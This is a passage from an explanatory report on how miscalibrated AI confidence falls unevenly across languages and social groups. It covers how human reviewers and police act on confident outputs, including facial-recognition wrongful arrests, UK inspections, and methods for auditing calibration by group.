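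The theory implies that models will make more of these errors about people and places that few documents describe, though it does not mention social groups. It also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. By that definition, a model that repeated a common falsehood about a minority would not be hallucinating.

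Tests in several languages broadly fit the theory. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that two mid-sized models answered factual questions most accurately in English. Their accuracy was lower in languages that are less closely related to English and presumably make up less of the training data. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found fairly small differences between 43 languages on questions from the PISA school tests. This may be because a reasoning problem supplies most of the information needed to solve it, while a factual question depends on what the model has memorised.

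### More confidence without more accuracy

Instruction tuning is a common form of further training on examples of requests and good responses, usually in English or another language with plenty of text. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small models on such examples and tested them in other languages. In Yoruba, which was not among the tuning languages, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose.

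The table shows averages over 42 languages for one of the tuning datasets.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% |

Tuning damaged calibration severely in the smallest model and modestly in the other two. But on a second test, with up to ten options per question, Mistral's calibration improved slightly after tuning. Terranova and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In their tests, instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement but improved the calibration of stated confidence.

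Huang and colleagues reduced the problem with label smoothing, which trains the model to give each correct answer slightly less than 100% probability. With label smoothing, Gemma's ECE after tuning was 4.4% instead of 31.7%, and its accuracy was almost the same. The method required no examples in the affected languages.

Miscalibrated models can also be underconfident. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models on two sets of questions that together cover more than 100 languages. The table shows results for four of those families on the smaller set, which covers 15 languages.

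| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. If an application withholds low-confidence answers, underconfidence will leave some people with fewer answers, while overconfidence will give them more wrong ones.

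Training on more languages seems to narrow the gap between English and other languages. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a gap of less than 2 points, while its predecessor, trained on 29, had a gap of 5. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the number of languages may not be the only reason.

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the problem. Researchers normally read a model's confidence from its final layer. This worked best for English, but for most other languages, probabilities from a slightly earlier layer were better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training mostly on English has adapted the final layer to English at the expense of other languages.

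### An English threshold applied to Tamil

A threshold chosen in English can fail in another language even if the model becomes less confident there. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* with 25 decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Software acts directly on these probabilities, for instance to block a harmful message or choose which tool should handle a request.

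The researchers gave the models the same questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct, then applied it to the other languages. The table shows average changes from English in percentage points.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
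|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In English, the models' confidence was on average only 0.4 points above their accuracy. Every model was less accurate in every other language, and on average confidence fell only half as much as accuracy.

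The threshold accepted 85% of the English answers and 80% of the Tamil ones. Out of 1,000 requests in each language, an application using this threshold would act on about 43 wrong answers in English and 80 in Tamil.

A stricter threshold for Tamil could bring accuracy back to 95%, but the models would then answer only 60% of requests. The share falls that far because the models' confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. Recalibrating the scores for each language on a few hundred labelled examples reduces the miscalibration.

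How closely confidence tracked accuracy depended heavily on the type of task. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points but confidence by only 3.3. The mismatch was largest on Swahili safety tests, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points more than confidence. On one of those tests, which asked whether a text was toxic, accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English.

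#### The choice of base model

Developers build decision models by further training a general-purpose base model, and the choice of base strongly affected accuracy in some languages. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 each lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 models each lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer had published a version of its model on Qwen3.8 and another on Google's Gemma 4. In Tamil, the Qwen3.8 version lost 15 points and the Gemma 4 version lost 3.

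Much of this difference existed before the developers did any training of their own. The original Gemma 4 was 3.9 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and the original Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points less accurate. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 on 24,000 English examples, the gap was 19.6 points. Replacing 8,000 of those examples with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 11.9 points.

However, a model can improve on the weak base it is built on. The original Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points in Tamil, but the two published models built on it lost 4.6 on average. Du and colleagues could not match that result with their own training, and the developers of the two models have not disclosed exactly what data they used.

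A buyer would have trouble spotting these weaknesses, because the main public ranking of decision models uses only English. The model that came first in Du and colleagues' multilingual tests was 17th in that ranking.

#### Tests translated by AI

Developers often create foreign-language tests by having a language model translate English ones. Du and colleagues compared human and AI translations of the same questions from two tests, and models scored higher on the AI translation in all 23 combinations of test and language. On a reading test, the gap between Tamil and English scores was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the AI translation.

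AI translations probably stay closer to the original English wording, which makes them easier for models that learned mainly from English. A developer who relies on them could conclude that a product works almost equally well in every language when it doesn't. About a fifth of the non-English questions in the main results were AI translations. On human translations alone, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and confidence by 2.2.

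Human translations may exaggerate the gap a little, because a loose or mistaken translation can make a question harder in any language. But the small differences between languages in *mmPISA-bench* can't be explained by AI translations being easier, because that comparison used human translations.

### Which languages get the larger model

Some systems save money by giving every question to a small model first, then passing the questions it answers with the least confidence to a larger one. If the same confidence score corresponds to different accuracy in different languages, speakers of some languages will get less access to the better model.

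Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with three pairs of models and three tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system pooled the questions from all four languages and passed on the half with the lowest confidence. In the most uneven case, the share passed on differed by 30 percentage points between languages.

The system usually sent a smaller share of English questions to the larger model, averaging 44% compared with 51% to 53% in the other languages. Giving each language an equal quota would have raised accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it slightly in the others. The small models were generally less confident outside English, so pooling the languages directed extra help to the speakers who were getting worse answers. Even so, accuracy in Urdu was only 48%. In three of the nine combinations of test and model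 pair, however, Bangla received the least help.

The small models' low confidence was a reasonable guide to which answers the larger model could correct in tests of reading and topic classification, but it was hardly better than chance on questions of knowledge and reasoning. Even in the most confident fifth of their answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The largest model in these experiments had only about 4 billion parameters, so pairs of stronger models may behave differently.

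### One added sentence about a patient

Language models can react to a person's dialect even if nobody mentions race, and to a stated identity that should make no difference to the answer. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added a sentence to each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim". They excluded psychiatry questions and any that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion.

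Nine models answered each version ten times, and the researchers calculated confidence with the entropy formula. The table shows changes in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Confidence, "heterosexual" | Confidence, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.40 | −3.05 | +0.14 | −0.13 |
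| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.65 | −7.21 | −1.99 | −5.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.74 | −2.92 | −0.95 | −2.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | −0.25 | −0.97 | −0.62 | −1.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.80 | −1.35 | −0.81 | −1.27 |

GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest example of confidence failing to follow accuracy. It made noticeably more mistakes when the patient was homosexual, but its average confidence hardly changed. A hospital that referred low-confidence cases to a doctor would have had almost no extra warning of these mistakes.

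The other eight models did become less confident. Across all nine, the sentence about a homosexual patient on average reduced accuracy by 2.7 points and confidence by 2.2, a much closer match than Du and colleagues found between languages. But an average can't show whether confidence fell on the questions the models got wrong.

Testoni and Calixto therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. With the sentence about a homosexual patient, every model's score rose, by 3% to 32%. They interpret this as a serious loss of calibration, but the Brier score usually rises when a model makes more mistakes, even if its calibration stays the same.

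Some of the drop in accuracy seems to come from adding any sentence about the patient's sexual orientation. Describing the patient as heterosexual lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, so a little over half of the 2.7-point drop was specific to describing the patient as homosexual. Using "gay" instead of "homosexual" gave similar results.

The paper also emphasises that combined identities can do more harm than either one alone. One medical model lost 2.4 points when the patient was homosexual, 1.1 when the patient was Catholic and 5.6 when the patient was both. But averaged over the nine models, adding a religion or atheism to "homosexual" produced losses of 2.4 to 3.0 points, about the same as "homosexual" alone.

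The effect persisted when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and asked for a written answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points when the patient was described as homosexual and by 0.6 points when the patient was described as heterosexual. In one case, GPT-5.1 originally explained correctly that liver disease had caused a patient's kidney failure. After the researchers added that the patient was homosexual, it attributed the kidney failure to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case suggested HIV.

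Sexual orientation is statistically related to the risk of some diseases, so a change in a model's answer doesn't necessarily come from a stereotype. For the same reason, deleting sexual orientation from medical records could remove information that doctors sometimes need.

### Pronouns and assumed identities

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, tested for gender bias in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. One system linked a male or neutral pronoun to "the surgeon" but did not link a female one.

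Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, used similar sentences to study confidence. They measured how much probability six language models gave to "him" and "her" in sentences about people with various occupations, then calculated a separate ECE for each pronoun. The direction of the gap depended on both the model and the test:

| Model | Test | ECE, male pronouns | ECE, female pronouns |
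|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GenderLex | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Winogender | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GenderLex | 5.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WinoBias | 25.9% | 12.1% |

In these figures, the "correct" pronoun was the one that human annotators thought fitted the stereotype. A model could get a perfect score by always choosing the stereotypical pronoun, so the figures do not measure how often the models are wrong about men or women.

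Researchers have also combined gender with 25 other identity markers, including race, nationality and body type. Five language models' confidence differed by as much as 40% between identities. It was lowest for people with two disadvantaged identities in roles that went against a stereotype. But confidence also fell when the sentence mentioned a privileged identity, much as accuracy fell when the patient was heterosexual.

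A model's stated confidence can depend on the persona it is given. Xu and colleagues told three models from 2024 to answer questions as a person of a particular race, gender or age. The models' accuracy stayed about the same, but their stated confidence followed stereotypes. It was higher for Asian personas than for those of other races, and lower for women than for other genders.

### Errors about voters

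Errors do not always fall most heavily on racial minorities. Some researchers supplement polls by using language models to predict how people would vote. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B on survey data from three US presidential elections. The models read a short profile of each voter, with details such as race, gender, education and ideology, and predicted which of the two main candidates the voter chose. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of voters.

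The errors varied most consistently with gender and education. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the predicted Democratic share and the share each group reported.

| Group | Model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men | Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| No education beyond high school | Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| No education beyond high school | Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

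Claude also overestimated the Democratic share among women, which made the gap between men and women about three times its real size.

Errors for racial groups varied between elections and models. For 2020, both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by about 14 points, but the survey included only 89 of them. The error for Black voters was under 1 point. For 2016, Claude had no statistically significant error for any racial group.

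Repeating the question did not expose the errors. Claude chose the same candidate in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Measured by that agreement, its confidence would be close to 100%, about 15 points higher than its accuracy of 85%.

Claude seemed to rely too heavily on some labels. When a profile contained only a person's gender, it chose the same candidate every time for that gender. Removing gender from the full profiles cut the largest error for either gender by 42%, and removing education cut the largest error for any education group by 64%. Removing race instead increased the error, and Claude underestimated the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points. Telling Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial community also increased the error for Native American voters in 2020, from 12 points to 26.

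## How people act on confident output, and who pays for it

Human review of an AI system's output only works if the reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong, and in experiments people have followed many of the wrong ones. Organisations often defend these systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the Home Office did with the UK's face search. When nobody catches an error, the damage depends heavily on whether the person affected has the money and time to fight it.

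### Why a second check often fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It happens partly because most reviewers have other work waiting and checking rarely turns up an error. If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who carefully checks every output will find nothing wrong in 49 cases out of 50.

Checking only low-confidence outputs is a sensible way to save time, but like abstention, it misses confident errors, which can be more common in the group the system already serves worst.

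Scores can also mislead reviewers who don't know the error rates behind them. Suppose face search software displays a similarity of 93%. This is the software's rating of how alike two photographs are, but an officer could easily read it as a 93% chance of having found the right person. If one stranger in a million scores that high, a database of 10 million photographs will contain about ten such strangers. Even if the suspect is in the database and scores just as high, only one of the roughly 11 high-scoring faces will be the right one.

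Checking a facial recognition match by looking at the photographs again adds less than one might expect, because the software has already picked out the people who look most like the suspect. In UK searches, an investigating officer who only compares the same two faces is repeating a check that a trained operator has already made. A phone record or a work rota would be a more useful test because it doesn't depend on appearance.

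### Experiments with biased advice

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to calls about men in a mental health crisis by either sending medical help or calling the police. Without advice, their choices did not depend on the man's race or religion. When a deliberately biased model recommended the police more often for African American and Muslim men, both the clinicians and the other participants called the police on those men more often.

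The form of the advice mattered. In another version, the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, and participants went back to treating the groups equally.

People screening job applicants also followed biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when the recommendations were neutral or absent. When the recommendations favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the advice. A recruiter might resist more if the system recommended a clearly weaker candidate.

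Medical evidence suggests that expertise only partly protects people from acting on AI errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing problems. Some saw predictions from systematically biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

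| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% |
| Prediction from a standard model | 75.9% |
| Prediction from a standard model, with an explanation | 77.4% |
| Prediction from a biased model | 61.7% |
| Prediction from a biased model, with an explanation | 63.9% |

The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. They made no clear difference, though they should have helped clinicians notice when a model was relying on something irrelevant. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, so a hospital can't assume that its staff will use a model's good advice and ignore the bad.

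These experiments used invented or written cases, and a wrong choice had no consequences for anyone. Reviewers may take more care with real decisions, but they have less time for each one.

### Confident wording

Chatbots usually express confidence in words instead of scores. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how people respond to expressions such as "I'm 100% sure it is" and "I think it's".

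Researchers had three language models from 2024 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and told them to include a phrase showing how sure they were. Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. For each of three languages, the researchers then recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English. Participants saw very hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer. They chose whether to rely on the AI or find the answer themselves.

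The researchers multiplied the share of people who relied on strong wording by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong:

risk = share who rely on strong wording × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
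| Risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Risk with Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

For every 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o in Japanese, people would rely on about 12 wrong ones, compared with 7 or 8 in English. Most of the phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese were weak, which matches how Japanese speakers tend to write. This weaker wording did not protect users, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A translated warning may therefore deter people less than the original.

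The risk figures are rough because they combine reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions, and they assume that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. Some of the language differences may also come from the test. A larger Llama model scored 67% in English but 34% in German, which was worse than its score in Japanese, even though its developer officially supports German and not Japanese. Its risk in French was almost the same as in English.

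The study covered only languages with plenty of training data, so it doesn't show how speakers of Tamil or Yoruba respond. Many models give those speakers less accurate answers, so they would face a higher risk of being misled if they trusted confident wording as much as the participants did.

Removing the confident phrases would not solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones. Language models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, so most of their errors are plain statements.

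### When people override the system

People do sometimes reject a system's advice, but this can help or harm a disadvantaged group.

In one of the more encouraging examples, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of these decisions. Following the tool alone would have produced an investigation rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, but the gap was 9 points with the workers' decisions. Workers said they considered each case as a whole and tried to adjust for the tool's limitations.

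A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because an investigation can protect a child as well as disrupt a family. But separate evidence suggests that these workers could recognise bad scores. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

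A 2011 Kentucky law told judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Alex Albright reported in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override this default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

People can also respond unevenly to the same advice. In an online experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), participants who saw a risk assessment raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

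The child welfare workers had grounds to disagree with the tool because they had information it lacked. The hospital doctors who could enrol patients below the automatic threshold also had extra information, but they corrected only a little of the racial gap. Extra information therefore makes useful overrides possible but does not guarantee them. The Kentucky results suggest that discretion can also bring back the bias that a score was meant to limit.

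### From a face match to a jail cell

Several reports in 2026 have described wrongful arrests by police in and around Jacksonville, Florida. In CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, Richard Dillon describes being arrested in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Face search software had matched a picture of the suspect to Dillon's photograph. Dillon told the police he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but they treated the match as key evidence against his alibi.

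The authorities later cleared Dillon. In June 2026, he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. They argue in the complaint that the police let the software "stand in for an investigation". McConvey (2026) similarly argues in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police treated possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as leads to investigate.

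The path from arrest to release is better documented in the case of Angela Lipps, which Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, recounts:

1. Police in North Dakota were investigating bank fraud. A face search that drew on billions of photographs from the internet picked out Lipps, who lived in Tennessee.
2. A North Dakota prosecutor charged Lipps with fraud and theft.
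3. On July 14, 2025, officers arrested Lipps, who was babysitting at home. A Tennessee county jail held her until October.
4. Officers then took her to North Dakota, where she stayed in a Fargo jail.
5. On December 24, a judge dismissed the charges. Lipps left jail after 163 days, in the North Dakota winter, with only the summer clothes she had been wearing when she was arrested.

Lipps had proof of being in Tennessee at the time of the fraud and had never been to North Dakota. Vagle argues that an ordinary investigation would have uncovered this before the arrest. The police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, and changed their AI policies. The software's maker replied that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required".

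#### The software's error and the investigators' error

The maker has a point. The software put forward the wrong person, but people decided to charge her, arrest her and keep her in jail. In other cases, the failure to check was even more obvious. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man who was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect in the description.

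The software still mattered. Without the search, investigators in North Dakota would have had no reason to suspect a woman in Tennessee. Both errors are necessary, and their rates multiply:

wrongful arrests = searches × share returning a wrong person × share of those errors that investigators miss

If 5% of 1,000 searches return a wrong person and investigators miss 2% of these errors, there will be one wrongful arrest. If they miss 20%, there will be ten. Better checks can therefore prevent most of the harm even when the software stays the same. But if the software returns a wrong person ten times as often for one group, equally good checks will leave that group with ten times as many wrongful arrests per search. When UK police returned to a lower threshold to get more leads, they also gave investigators more wrong faces to catch.

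Asking a witness is often a poor way to check a face search. Police may put the person the software matched into a photo line-up, and a witness can honestly pick that person because of the same resemblance that misled the software. In 2024, Detroit police agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up, as part of settling a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020.

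### What the number of known cases can show

In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight US wrongful arrests linked to face searches. In June 2026, CBS News put the number at "over a dozen". The first six people whose cases became public, the sixth in 2023, were all Black. The race of those arrested in later cases is less well documented.

We can't calculate an error rate from these numbers because nobody knows how many arrests in the United States have followed a face search. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests but 0.015% of 100,000.

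The count of cases is also incomplete. Defendants may never learn that police used a face search, because reports do not always mention it. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence won't appear in the count, and prosecutors may drop a case without anyone investigating what went wrong. The known cases mostly involve people who found out about the search and whose case interested a lawyer or journalist.

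The racial pattern is consistent with the higher false positive rates that many tests have found for Black people, but it does not show how much the software contributes. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, hold more photographs of Black people or check their alibis less carefully. Researchers would need records of every search, including unsuccessful ones, to separate these explanations.

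### What UK inspectors found

The UK government asked the police inspectorate to examine face searches after the National Physical Laboratory's results showed bias in the software. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. About three-quarters returned a possible match, which left police with roughly 590 results a day to check.

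Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches stored photographs. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to passages Bot Mutiny quotes from the report. Intelligence can give police a reason to look into someone, but they need further evidence before they act. Some investigators made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

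Inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which makes a reliable result less likely. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still come up as matches. Police did not always log their searches.

The inspection found a weakness in the human check the Home Office had relied on, but it doesn't show how often that check fails. "A small number of cases" could mean a low rate of mistakes or partly reflect poor records. If nobody logged a search, an inspector would have trouble tracing a bad arrest back to it.

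The inspectorate called for a clearer legal framework, stronger national standards, and better governance and oversight. It said the law had not kept up with the technology, making it harder for forces to know when they could use a search and what safeguards they needed. Ben Russell, the police lead on facial recognition, said forces were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its potential.

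An earlier warning came in August, when the data protection regulator's audits of a sample of police forces found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

#### The government's safeguards

The government announced its plans on November 4, a week before the inspectorate published its report. The main measures in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) are:

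- an independent watchdog, which in extreme cases could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology
- a requirement for rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race
- a law requiring police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence
- a legal code of practice for police, and a separate one for businesses such as shops
- a new algorithm for searching stored photographs, available to forces from 2027

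Bias testing and better software address the first error, in which the system matches the wrong face. Preventing the second, in which an officer mistakes a lead for evidence, will depend more on the code of practice, which the government has not yet written. In explaining the new law, the Home Office said police would use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people could be in an area. That describes live cameras in the street, but not searches of stored photographs.

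William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how the government will define necessity and proportionality, what meaningful oversight will involve, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The government intends to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill, so none of these protections is law yet.

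### Why the same error costs some people more

People have to spend money to prove a system wrong before they receive any compensation. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville, whom Payne calls "Nick", who lost $45,000 as a result of a wrongful arrest. A court also ordered him to stay away from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to erase the case from the records, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

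Somebody without $45,000 would have had fewer ways to respond. US courts appoint lawyers for defendants who face jail and can't afford one, but many of these lawyers have very heavy caseloads. They may have little time to find the shop receipt or phone record that proves an alibi, or to question a face search that the police barely mention.

Bail makes the difference larger. Many defendants can go home before trial if they pay a deposit, while those who can't pay stay in jail. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018), Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang estimated the effect of detention by comparing defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Release before trial lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer people pleaded guilty. It also raised the chance of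 having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points.

Most of those defendants had not been arrested because of software, and some were guilty. But innocent people also face pressure to plead guilty. Nijeer Parks, a Black man whom New Jersey police arrested in 2019 after a false face match, was jailed for ten days and spent about $5,000 on his defence. He had earlier convictions and considered a plea deal because he feared a long sentence if he lost at trial. A receipt showed he had been 30 miles away at the time of the crime.

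Someone jailed for 163 days would also lose about $14,000 in pay at $15 an hour for a 40-hour week, even if their employer kept the job open. Without savings to cover the rent, they could lose their home before a judge looked at the evidence. Lipps had to rely on donations to leave North Dakota.

The same problem arises outside criminal courts, where people often have no right to a free lawyer. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. It relied largely on fixed rules instead of a trained model, but its accusations looked just as definite. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, the state had taken money from many people's wages and tax refunds. People had a limited time to appeal, and some never saw the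 notices.

Unequal power to appeal also distorts the record of a system's mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly accuses 100 people in each of two equally large groups. Fifty people in the first group appeal, but only 10 in the second do, because the other 90 can't get advice or time off work. If every appeal succeeds, the agency's records will show 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the agency judged the system by those records, it would wrongly conclude that the system made one-fifth as many errors in the group that was less able to appeal.

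## How unequal errors are found and reduced

Appeals and complaints undercount errors among people who can't easily appeal, so developers have to look for unequal errors themselves. They can do this fairly well for large groups with reliable records. Reducing the errors is harder, and most remedies require more data about the groups for which the least data exists.

### Checking calibration group by group

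The simplest check is to run a model on people whose outcomes are already known and calculate its overconfidence for each group. The main difficulty is chance. If a model is right about 80% of a group, the margin of error on that figure depends on how many people the test includes:

| People in the group | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
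| 5,000 | ±1.1 points |

With 200 people, a developer can't tell an overconfidence of 4 points from none at all.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is even less reliable for small groups. It averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring the sign, so random errors add up instead of cancelling. In a group of 100 people split evenly into ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 10 percentage points. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues found that on small datasets, switching from ordinary ECE to a smoothed version could change which correction looked best.

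Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Careful auditors therefore widen their margins of error as they add groups, which makes real problems in small groups harder to detect.

Developers may not know which groups to check. Kelly and Smyth suggest sorting people by each available variable and ranking the variables by the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. For a model that predicted income from census records, the average gap was 10.0 points when people were sorted by years of education, 9.6 by age and 7.9 by weekly working hours. The gap was 23 points at the worst age.

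### An audit that searches for errors

Modenesi and colleagues designed an audit to find errors nobody has thought to look for. It needs people's records, their outcomes and the model's predictions, but no access to the model itself, so outsiders can use it on a commercial product. It works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into three parts: 40% for building a model, if necessary, 30% for forming groups of similar people and 30% for testing.
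2. On the second part, train a random forest to predict the outcome. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about their records. Two people count as similar if many trees sort them into the same place.
3. Link each person to about 30 of the most similar people, and divide the resulting network into clusters, called pockets.
4. Form a second set of pockets with a simpler method that gives most weight to the strongest individual predictors.
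5. Assign the people in the third part to these pockets. In each pocket, calculate the average prediction minus the average outcome, both overall and for each demographic group.
6. Skip any comparison with fewer than 100 people on either side, or too few expected cases of the outcome, and report it as untested.
7. Flag a pocket if its margin of error, widened to allow for all the tests, excludes zero.

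Keeping the second and third parts separate matters because a search through enough records will always find some group of records whose error rate looks high by chance. Checking the same kind of records in a fresh sample shows whether the problem is real.

#### Where the audit won and lost

To test the audit, the researchers planted errors in otherwise perfect predictions. In a typical case, they raised the predicted risk by 10 points for members of one demographic group in one part of the data. They compared the audit with other ways of grouping people, such as by predicted risk. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for flagging more of the affected people and fewer others.

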